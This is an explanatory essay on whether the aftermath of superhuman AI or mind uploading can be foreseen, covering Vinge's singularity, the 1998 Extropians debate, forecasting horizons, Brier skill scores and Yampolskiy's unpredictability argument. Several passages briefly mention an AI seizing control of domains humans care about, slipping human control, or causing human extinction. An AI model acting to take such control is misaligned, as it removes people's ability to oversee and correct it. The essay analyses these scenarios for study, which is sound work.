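# Whether the consequences of superhuman AI or mind uploading can be foreseen

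## Where does the claim that the future cannot be foreseen come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition that begins when people, or the machines they build, create an intelligence greater than human. Most writing on the subject is about whether and when the transition will come, and whether humans would survive it. Some writers also hold that nobody living before the transition can say anything informative about what follows it. A few make this part of the definition. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, for instance, counts inherent unpredictability as the fourth element of the term. Others use the term only for the transition and treat unpredictability as a separate claim that might be false.

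The claim that the future cannot be foreseen has a fairly short history, most of which involves Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes superintelligences as "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds", and Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

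Transformative AI is defined differently, as AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not any system thinks better than people in every domain.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which intelligent systems design more intelligent successors at a rising rate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three kinds by what AI must improve to sustain the feedback. The first requires only that AI improve software. The second also requires AI to advance chip technology, and the third requires it to expand chip production as well. Forethought expects AI to take over software improvement first. Software feedback also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

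An upload is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". Augmentation means raising human intelligence by biological means or by close connection to computers.

These distinctions affect the argument about foresight. An upload running at ordinary speed would be no cleverer than the person it copied, and a transformative AI might be a very capable tool in a society that humans still run. If the future cannot be foreseen because it will contain minds greater than ours, then neither technology makes it unforeseeable by itself.

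### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest use of "singularity" for technological change that Vinge knew of is in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching some essential singularity in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Taken literally, this means that life as people knew it would stop, but it leaves open whether anyone could describe the new life in advance.

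In a 2001 interview in the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge read more into von Neumann's words, taking him to mean that progress would become so advanced as to make the situation unknowable. He said this was much like his own idea, except that von Neumann was thinking of technological progress in general, while he meant the moment when technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

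The second precursor of the claim is a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. He argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

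In the passage that later writers quote, Good made a forecast with some confidence, though he was wrong about the date. He drew no conclusion there about what people can know.

Neither man had anything infinite in view, although the mathematical word suggests it. A version of the idea in which quantities do go to infinity came from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and suppose the designers are themselves AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year by the outside clock, the next six months, and so on. The total is

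2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and within those four years the speed passes every finite level. Physical law rules this out, as Chalmers notes, though he thinks both speed and intelligence might still climb a long way before they reached the limit. He reserves "singularity" for Good's feedback process and lists the unpredictable consequences of rapid change under a "loose sense" of the word.

### Vinge's wall

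By his own account, Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then published a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he described this piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then have reached a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he said the prospect already troubled a number of his fellow science fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that the world remained intelligible.

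The full argument came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
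- interfaces so intimate that their human users reasonably count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved so steadily that Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The list does not include uploading, but much of it is augmentation, which Vinge called "intelligence amplification" and thought was very likely an easier route than AI. So the obstacle to foresight, as he conceived it, did not depend on the greater mind being a machine.

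Vinge used a comparison with evolution to explain why this change would defeat prediction when the steam engine and the telephone had not. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests possibilities in the world itself. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. People still did the inventing after earlier inventions changed what they had to work with, but this change would alter the inventor too. "Since the creative impetus would not be from us," Vinge said in the 2001 interview, the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable".

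The fact that someone else will do the inventing does not by itself make the results unknowable. The argument also needs a premise, roughly that our models of the future are basically models of what humans would do, and that nothing else we know would still apply. Vinge did not argue for such a premise at length. He wrote of the first months after the transition, "I have only analogies to point to", and offered the rise of humankind as his analogy.

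Vinge also described what kind of mind would be hard to foresee. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in quality, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He thought even our present ideas of good and evil depend on minds being isolated and unchanging, with limited communication between them, which would no longer be true in the new era. A fast upload would be only weakly superhuman, at least at first, which is one reason to expect the argument for unforeseeability to be weaker for uploads.

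The 1993 essay also contains the image people remember, that writers of "hard" science fiction "felt an opaque wall across the future". These writers try to say specifically what technology may do. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future. Even interplanetary empires now seemed a matter for posthumans, as only galactic ones had before.

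SF Encyclopedia describes several ways novelists have got around the wall. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) shows the remaking of the solar system through characters who watch from outside and keep their essential humanity, and his *Singularity Sky* (2003) sets the event well before the story opens. In Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters are in stasis while, the book implies, the rest of humanity goes through the singularity and vanishes. All these approaches avoid telling the story from within a superhuman mind. The difficulty of writing such a story is weaker evidence against forecasting than it looks, because a novel needs motives, dialogue and the details of daily life. Forecasting whether humans will still hold property, or how fast an economy might grow, requires much less. Being unable to imagine the details a novel needs does not show that these forecasts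 are impossible.

Vinge's essay supports this, because it is full of predictions. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment, and he expected the transition itself to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought competition between states and firms would defeat any attempt to forbid the technology. He considered the physical extinction of the human race one possible result, and predicted that a posthuman world would still have plenty of niches for minds of roughly human ability. He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance curves would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and a golden age with no further progress would follow. Some of these forecasts concern the approach to the transition, but others concern its aftermath, and he would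 have left those out if he had believed that literally nothing could be said about it. Yet two years later he told *Wired*, in a quotation that Elon University preserves, that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point".

### The 1998 discussion and Bostrom's three claims

By the late 1990s the idea had set off thousands of conversations, but Hanson thought they tended to range so widely that they rarely examined any one point, so he organised a debate. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Anyone could then join in from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. Good was invited but did not comment, nor did another invitee, Gunther Stent, whose end-of-progress "golden age" Vinge had used as his alternative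 scenario. Those who commented included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky (a writer on AI) and Hanson.

Much of the later argument about foresight starts with the email discussion of Vinge's singularity concept. In his replies, Vinge said the most common objection he had met until then was that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. The participants mostly accepted that such a mind could be built, but disputed his claim that the future after that would be unknowable, including his comparison of humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes fifteen of the emails, the first with the subject line "Are posthumans understandable?" In response to the criticism, Vinge partly retreated to a milder claim that progress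 would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight of the comments as a book chapter.

Bostrom's comment did the most to clarify the terms. It distinguished at least three meanings of "singularity": verticality, a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast; superintelligence, the creation of superhuman AI; and unpredictability, a point beyond which we know very little and cannot know more. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell which were part of Vinge's definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal, but thought it worth settling so that people did not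 misunderstand one another.

The three do come apart, and it is easy to construct the cases.

- **Superintelligence without verticality.** A superhuman mind might find each further improvement harder than the last, or might have to wait for experiments that take as long as they ever did. Max More, another of the thirteen, raised doubts of this kind. Vinge himself called verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.
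- **Verticality without superintelligence.** Solomonoff also considered a "population explosion", a rapidly growing number of artificial researchers. Progress could become very fast that way even if no single researcher was brighter than a good human one.
- **Unpredictability without either.** Alexander Chislenko, also a commentator, thought that for most people the point had already arrived, because nobody had a relevant model of the technological society they lived in.
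- **Verticality and superintelligence without unpredictability.** This was the combination that Bostrom thought quite possible. The new minds would have goals, and their makers would have had a hand in setting them.

Bostrom regretted that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because it tended "to create a mental block". Hanson made the same complaint in almost the same words. Once unpredictability is in the definition, anyone who forecasts life after the singularity seems to have misunderstood the word, and nobody has to examine the forecast.

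### Three schools, and the event horizon

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2007) classified the field again, this time into schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and an ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
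| Event horizon | Minds better than human will make a future different in kind from anything that human brains produced | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

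Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast what 2099 will be like. That person contradicts the strong event horizon claim by trying to predict what a superhuman mind will do. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would no longer keep to a schedule set by human engineers.

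Vinge compared the future to the center of a black hole in his 1983 editorial, but not in the 1993 essay or its reworded version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), which instead describes a point at which old models "must be discarded". The Long Now Foundation explains how the center of a black hole differs from its event horizon. The event horizon limits what an outsider can see, because it is the region where light and everything else disappears from our universe into the hole. The singularity is the object at the center, where the theory fails and, in Stephen Hawking's words, "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge told the 1998 commentators that he meant something like the failure of a theory, a place where a smooth, simple model stops working and "some more complicated description is necessary". On this reading, the term "singularity" does not imply that the future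 is completely unforeseeable, because a more complicated model could still describe it.

The label "event horizon" comes from Yudkowsky's list. LessWrong, a discussion site, now defines the event horizon thesis as the view that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way qualitatively different from those of other technologies. Its entry traces the name to the horizon of a black hole and then quotes Vinge's 1993 sentence about discarded models, which may be how people came to associate the comparison with that later text.

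More recently, people have used the phrase to refer to the other well-known property of an event horizon, that whatever crosses it cannot come back. Elon Musk used it this way in February 2025, when he wrote that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity. So did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025 that we were already past it and that the takeoff had begun. Whether a process can be reversed does not determine whether it can be foreseen. A fall from a roof, for example, is irreversible but entirely foreseeable. When Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described it as "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. That description is closer to the accelerating change school, whose strong claim is that people can predict the future by extrapolating the curve.

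## How can an epistemic horizon be defined and tested?

An epistemic horizon is a point in time or in technological change beyond which people today cannot make informative predictions. Whether one exists depends on what counts as informative, which writers on the singularity have defined in at least seven ways. Under some of these definitions, a single fact about physics is enough to show that there is no horizon. Under others, hardly anyone would deny that there is one. Still others are worded so loosely that it is hard to say what evidence would count against a horizon.

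### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

Under the most extreme definition, which takes Vinge's phrase "completely unknowable" literally, people today can know nothing about what follows the transition. Nielsen gave several counterexamples, any one of which refutes this claim. If relativity is right, nobody will send a signal faster than light, however clever they are. Computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution even on a quantum computer, so a superintelligence with such a computer will not have one either. Present physics may turn out to be wrong, but that doubt applies just as much to predictions about next week.

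On 7 September 1998, the second day of the open debate, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that Vinge did not mean the word literally, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Vinge's replies were less definite. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against his critics and said that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible to him, but his intuition still favoured the strong version.

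Nielsen offered a definition that allows more useful debate. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and counted an event as unpredictable only if we have no grounds for favouring some outcomes over others. Prediction in this sense doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very probable. On this account, anyone who can rule out a few possibilities, or show that one is more likely than another, has refuted the claim that the future after the transition is unpredictable.

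The result of this test depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone knows nothing about whether humans will survive the transition, and so gives extinction and survival a probability of one half each. Someone equally ignorant lists three outcomes (extinction, survival in control, survival without control) and gives each a third, which makes survival twice as likely as extinction. Nobody can give equal probabilities to the outcomes on every list at once, so a claim of unpredictability in Nielsen's sense needs a stated list of outcomes.

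Nielsen expected his predictions to be far less reliable than today's, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are hard enough to forecast now. But he noted that a horizon might prevent prediction in some subjects and not others. He called an AI "dominant" if it seized control of every area where humans care about being in charge. A superintelligence that instead occupied its own niche would leave much of human life about as predictable as before.

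On 16 September, in the emails by Finney and colleagues, Vinge restated his milder claim that superhuman minds would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He added that this placed no restriction on what the posthuman world would be like, and that he enjoyed speculating about it. He also ranked the ways the transition might go. He thought a very sudden one, through finely distributed computer systems, was most likely, followed by no singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software. He called such betting foolish, and he ranked only how the transition would arrive, not what would follow. Still, the ranking suggests he did not think all possibilities were equally likely.

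Hanson was exasperated because Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. Hanson had already granted that it was hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable".

The restatement is a comparison, so testing it requires a measure of how well people understood earlier advances. One could record how much educated outsiders understood of an explanation of the transistor soon after its invention, and how well they grasped what it might change. One could then do the same for technologies produced by superhuman designers. If outsiders did equally well, Vinge was wrong. But he did not say how large a drop in understanding would count as "qualitative", so a modest one would not show whether he was right.

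Nielsen also mentioned in passing that understanding something differs from being able to predict it. A physicist can understand a roulette wheel completely without knowing where the ball will stop, while a passenger who has no idea how a jet engine works can say with great confidence which city the plane will reach. Many effects of posthuman technology might therefore be easy to foresee even if the technology itself baffled us.

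After Vinge weakened the claim, Hanson thought the remaining dispute was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to envision. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI. If Hanson was right, nearly everyone accepts that there is some horizon, and they disagree about how near it is.

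### Horizons that move with the observer

Chislenko disliked the word "singularity" and preferred "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer and never stays in one place. Michael Lorrey, another member of the email list, used this idea to argue against Vinge. He said that people approaching the singularity will be raising their own intelligence, so they will see further than we do. Lorrey concluded that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" and that nobody will ever reach it. In a reply to the list, Legg (1998) quotes an objection from den Otter, another participant, that if "singularity" means the emergence of superintelligence, it is a real event with a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away.

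Lorrey and den Otter were talking about different things. The creation of a superhuman mind has a date, but the limit of foresight can be dated only relative to a particular forecaster. In another email, Bostrom proposed a separate name for that limit, "the horizon".

On 19 September, Vinge partly conceded the point, agreeing that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. But the word "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, to which people had been able to adapt with ordinary mental flexibility. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person afterward.

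If Lorrey meant only that every finite mind has limits, no evidence could refute him. But he also made the testable claim that foresight improves fast enough to offset the quickening pace of change. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives some reason to doubt this. It quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who says that when people forecast a series of measurements over time, uncertainty builds up until the predictions are useless past some time horizon, and extra computing power does little to help.

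A simple model shows why. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every *d* years, and the forecast stays useful until the error has grown by a factor of *R*. It is then useful for

H = d × log₂ R years.

If errors double every year and R is 1,000, the forecaster can see about ten years ahead. A forecaster whose starting information is a thousand times more precise has an R of 1,000,000 and can see about twenty years ahead. If the pace of change then doubles, so that errors double every six months, the better forecaster can again see only about ten years ahead. Every time the pace doubles, R has to be squared to keep the horizon where it was. Lorrey could reply that a cleverer observer will find a better model instead of taking finer measurements, and the arithmetic does not apply where errors do not compound in this way. But the horizon does not automatically stay at a distance because the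 observer is improving.

A receding horizon also doesn't help people who don't keep up. Lorrey himself thought that some people alive in 1998 already could not understand the internet culture of the time. A claim about a horizon has to specify whose it is, because what augmented people may be able to foresee in 2050 does not tell us what anyone can foresee now. The observer may be an organisation. Chislenko thought that research conglomerates might build increasingly accurate models of a society that its individual members no longer understood.

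### Limits set by present knowledge

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is the "prediction horizon", where rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience". Because this definition refers to "current" knowledge, research could push the horizon back. It also names two possible causes, which researchers can investigate separately. If rapid change alone is sufficient, forecasters should already have failed during past periods of rapid change. History contains no direct case to study if only superhuman intelligence has this effect.

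A single informative forecast based on what we know today would refute Sandberg's definition, as worded, if it came true after the transition. His earlier definition, from the 1990s, is harder to refute. It describes a date after which we cannot predict or understand *much* of what is going on because it gets too weird, so a handful of correct forecasts would be compatible with it. Vinge said in his replies that this "wall" was part of what he had wanted to convey.

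Most of Sandberg's paper is about models of growth, and one of these shows how a model can have a horizon when its users do not. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people produce more ideas, better technology then feeds more people, and the population L obeys

dL/dt = cL², with the solution L = 1 / (c(T − t)).

Sandberg thinks a model that predicts an infinite population at time T can fit the past quite well and then stop applying before T. World population departed from this kind of curve in the 1970s, and demographers kept forecasting it with other equations, so a model's breakdown is a horizon only for someone who has no other model.

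In 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar drew the boundary differently. His "technological horizon" encloses the possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we know now about both AI and the society that will use it. He constrains both because a forecaster who lets society change arbitrarily has to invent a whole world along with the technology, and if the AI may be anything imaginable, few rules limit the speculation. Within the horizon, Lazar looks for features of a system that make good or bad results more likely in a given setting, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. For example, because a few platform companies already have great power in the economy, he expects AI agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised to create strong centralising tendencies, though he does not say that centralisation is inevitable.

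Lazar suspects that transformative AI is inside this horizon. He uses the term for AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every sector of society and has unprecedented capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. That definition might suggest that such AI is outside the horizon, and Lazar sees the appeal of this view. He writes that forecasting a world of unconstrained scientific progress would be like forecasting the result of asking a genie for infinite wishes. But he sees a non-trivial chance that transformative AI will arrive within a decade. If it does, he expects its design to resemble that of current systems, its makers to be the companies now at the frontier, and the large structures of society to look roughly as they do today. He grants that reasonable experts disagree.

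These reasons are stronger for the moment transformative AI arrives than for the years afterwards, because by Lazar's own definition it soon alters the society he wanted to hold roughly fixed. He partly allows for this by preferring to trace how the present social order would change, stage by stage, rather than picture how things might look in ten years. But each stage begins from the uncertain result of the one before. His position does have the merit of being testable. It would clearly fail if transformative AI came from a design quite unlike today's, or arrived after society had already changed a great deal. It would also fail if both of his conditions held but the tendencies he expected did not appear.

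### Possibilities nobody has listed

To assign probabilities, a person must be able to list the possible outcomes. Unawareness means being unable to list them, whereas someone who is merely uncertain, such as a person waiting for a coin to land, knows the outcomes but not which will occur. A person in 1700 who tried to foresee the twentieth century would have been unaware of radio, and so could not have given it even a low probability.

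Chislenko argued that forecasters tend to follow whichever quantity is growing most dramatically at the time. First it was population, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and by 1998 it was computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to that growth. He expected people to lose interest in computing power too and start watching something that nobody yet measured, so even accurate forecasts of the measured quantities may miss what matters.

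Mitchell Porter, one of the thirteen commentators, suggested a partial remedy. He proposed collecting all the scenarios, finding the assumptions on which they differ, and turning each assumption into a question. The questions form the axes of a table, and each cell is a combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells, and an empty cell is a scenario that no one has thought through. The method is good at finding neglected combinations of answers to known questions, but it cannot produce a question that no one has thought of.

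A claim that forecasters are unaware of some possible outcomes can be tested after the fact. The forecasters list the outcomes they can think of, add "something else", and put a probability on each. They were aware of what happened if it was on the list, but if "something else" keeps happening much more often than they expected, they were unaware of some outcomes. They can always make a list complete by using broad categories, such as whether or not humans are extinct in 2100. So unawareness, like unpredictability, depends on how much detail the forecast must include.

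### A measure of foresight

Meteorologists have long had a way of scoring forecasts. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, then

Brier score = average of (p − o)².

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

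A low score can simply mean that the questions were easy, so scorers compare it with a reference. The usual reference is a forecaster who knows only the base rate, the frequency of the outcome in comparable cases, and gives that same number every time. Let the base rate be 0.3. The reference forecaster says 0.3 and is wrong by 0.7 in the 30% of cases where the event happens, and by 0.3 in the other 70%:

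0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

Forecast skill is the proportion by which someone improves on this:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / base-rate score).

A forecaster with a score of 0.147 has a skill of 1 − 0.147/0.21 = 0.3. This is modest, since a forecaster could reach it by giving about 62% to every event that went on to happen and 38% to every one that did not. Skill is zero for a forecaster who only matches the base rate and negative for one who does worse. Someone who gave 90% to every one of these events would score 0.57 and have a skill of −1.7.

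Skill is a stricter standard than Nielsen's. A forecaster who gives every yes-or-no question a 30% chance of "yes" thinks "no" is more likely, so each event is predictable to them in Nielsen's sense, but they have no skill.

With this measure, the epistemic horizon is the lead time at which skill drops below a chosen threshold. Suppose forecasters' skill starts at 0.6 and halves with every five years of lead time. It falls below a threshold of 0.1 after about thirteen years, and below 0.05 after about eighteen. Because skill never reaches zero, the position of the horizon is partly a convention. Hanson likewise thought our view of the future fades gradually, as it always has, without a sharp edge.

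Vinge's event horizon would produce a different curve, with forecasting skill dropping sharply once superhuman minds exist. A test would compare two sets of forecasts, all made fifteen years ahead, one about a world that still has no superhuman minds and the other about a world that has just acquired them. Skill should be about the same in both sets if foresight merely fades with time, but much lower in the second if the event horizon thesis is right.

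### One transition, several horizons

How far ahead something can be predicted depends on the question. Forecasters can say years ahead that July in London will be warmer than January, but they can say only days ahead whether it will rain there on 14 July. The horizon for predictions about a superintelligence varies at least as much.

| What someone tries to predict | Example | What happens to skill as lead time grows |
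|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Which design a superhuman engineer will choose next | Probably falls quickly |
| Broad outcomes | Whether humans still own most land twenty years after the transition | Disputed; most of the argument about foresight concerns questions like this |
| Limits | Whether anyone sends a signal faster than light | Hardly falls, if present physics is right |
| Experiences | What it is like to think as a posthuman does | Nobody can compute it, because observers have no agreed way to settle who was right |

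The last row partly explains why the commentators in 1998 talked past one another. Bostrom thought we might know a superintelligence's goals, and even what sort of world it would build, without having any feeling for what living there would be like. He allowed that posthumans could in that sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but this would not stop us from predicting much of their behaviour. Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities. A novelist could no longer write about such a world, though an economist might record "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

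The amount of detail also matters within each row. Finney's email illustrates this with insects, which people often cite to show how helpless we would be before posthumans. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it treats one as a large animal that may be dangerous, and flies away. At that level of detail, its model of humans is fairly good. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for ages with models no richer than this. Finney thought people might similarly foresee a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. The analogy should not give much comfort, because coarse predictions are worth having only if they cover the questions on which one's life depends, and a butterfly's model does not include pesticides or the draining of a meadow.

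### Testing a horizon before anyone reaches it

Nobody can yet compute a Brier score for forecasts about the consequences of superhuman AI, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. The transition will only partly solve this problem, because it may happen just once, and one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Somebody who gave a 70% chance to an event that occurred scores 0.09, while somebody who said 100% without good reason scores a perfect 0. Asking a hundred questions about the same transition helps less than it seems to, because the answers will be correlated. Human extinction, for example, would leave nobody to score the forecasts and would settle the questions about wages, property and population all at once.

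There is no obvious base rate either. A scorer might take the reference class to be earlier technological revolutions, or cases in which one species displaced another, and these would give different base rates and therefore different skill scores. In the example above, if the scorer had picked a base rate of 0.1 for events that happened 30% of the time, the reference score would be 0.25, and the same forecaster would appear to have a skill of 0.41 instead of 0.3.

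Researchers can still test for a horizon indirectly. They can measure how forecasters' skill declines with lead time on ordinary questions, which gives a rough upper limit on skill for harder ones. They can also ask people to predict the behaviour of machines that already surpass them at some task, and see whether skill falls as the gap in ability widens. For past upheavals, they can compare forecasts that spanned the change with forecasts of equal lead time that did not. None of those upheavals involved minds greater than human, so good results from history would weaken the event horizon thesis without refuting it. Bad results would be stronger evidence, since forecasters who cannot predict what follows an ordinary revolution are unlikely to predict what follows superhuman AI or mind uploading.

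Another approach is to score forecasts about the period before the transition. In 1998, Vinge named several symptoms to watch for. If people kept building large systems by conventional software engineering, and the systems kept failing, he would bet against a singularity. If the most powerful systems came to need biological terms to describe them, perhaps in ten or fifteen years, then the singularity was probably on its way. Neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, fit the second description fairly well. This is some evidence that Vinge understood what would lead to the transition. It is much weaker evidence that he or anyone else can foresee what follows, because the disputed thesis is that models which work up to the transition stop working at that point.

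Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. Lazar cites machine learning systems that discriminate against minorities. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of the early literature would have feared, and he credits the researchers who exposed the danger and proposed remedies. Naive scoring would penalize a forecaster whose unconditional prediction of widespread harm had helped prevent it. It is fairer to score a conditional forecast of what will happen if developers deploy such systems carelessly. However, a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, and many people are working to prevent the conditions in the most serious warnings about superintelligence.

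## Can a less intelligent mind predict a more intelligent one?

The most common argument that we can't foresee what follows superhuman AI has five steps when written out in full, though LessWrong gives it in two sentences.

1. Suppose a person could always predict what a superintelligence would do.
2. Whatever problem this person faced, they could work out what the superintelligence would do about it, and then do the same.
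3. Their decisions would then be exactly as good as the superintelligence's.
4. Anyone whose decisions are as good on every problem is as intelligent.
5. No person is as intelligent as a superintelligence, so nobody can always predict what one would do.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction. He assumes that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, and infers that this person can make the same decisions and is therefore as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that the assumption is false. He defines "unpredictability" as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals.

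The contradiction arises only if the predictions never fail, so the proof shows that at least one prediction will fail, but not how many. Someone who foresaw 95 of every 100 decisions could still be far less intelligent than the mind they were predicting, because the five they missed might be the ones that mattered. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than random. He thinks there is a limit on how good they can get, but he does not derive a figure for it.

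An unbroken run of correct predictions is a very demanding standard. A club player might guess each of a chess program's moves correctly half the time, which would be respectable, but the chance of guessing 40 in a row would be 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Failing to meet this standard is therefore weak evidence of how much the player can foresee.

The argument also doesn't depend on the size of the gap in intelligence. Its five steps work just as well if "a superintelligence" is replaced with "a doctor who knows more than I do", and patients indeed cannot always predict what such a doctor will prescribe. Because the argument applies equally to doctors, it cannot support the event horizon thesis, which holds that superintelligence is unpredictable in a new way.

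Step 4 needs a qualification. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, limits the claim to what people can predict "without machine aid". Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. But a beginner could find out its moves by running an identical copy, without getting any better at chess. This is little help with a superintelligence, because running an exact copy means creating the thing whose behaviour one wanted to predict beforehand.

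Yampolskiy also appeals to general results about computation. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a certain output. The theorem applies to methods that must work for every program, intelligent or not, and engineers still prove that particular programs behave as they should. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility seems a bigger obstacle. It holds that the only way to find out what some processes do is to run them. But Yampolskiy cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that they could predict some irreducible processes by ignoring the small-scale details.

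The proof alone does not support his conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Hardly anyone can predict what a pocket calculator will display when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers, but everyone knows that the calculator will not hurt them. To call a system safe, people need to know that its actions will stay within certain bounds, not what each action will be.

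### Moves and outcomes

Chess players' ratings show how someone can be unable to predict a stronger player's moves and yet predict the result of the game. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 800 points this is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games and cannot say how the other 99 will be lost.

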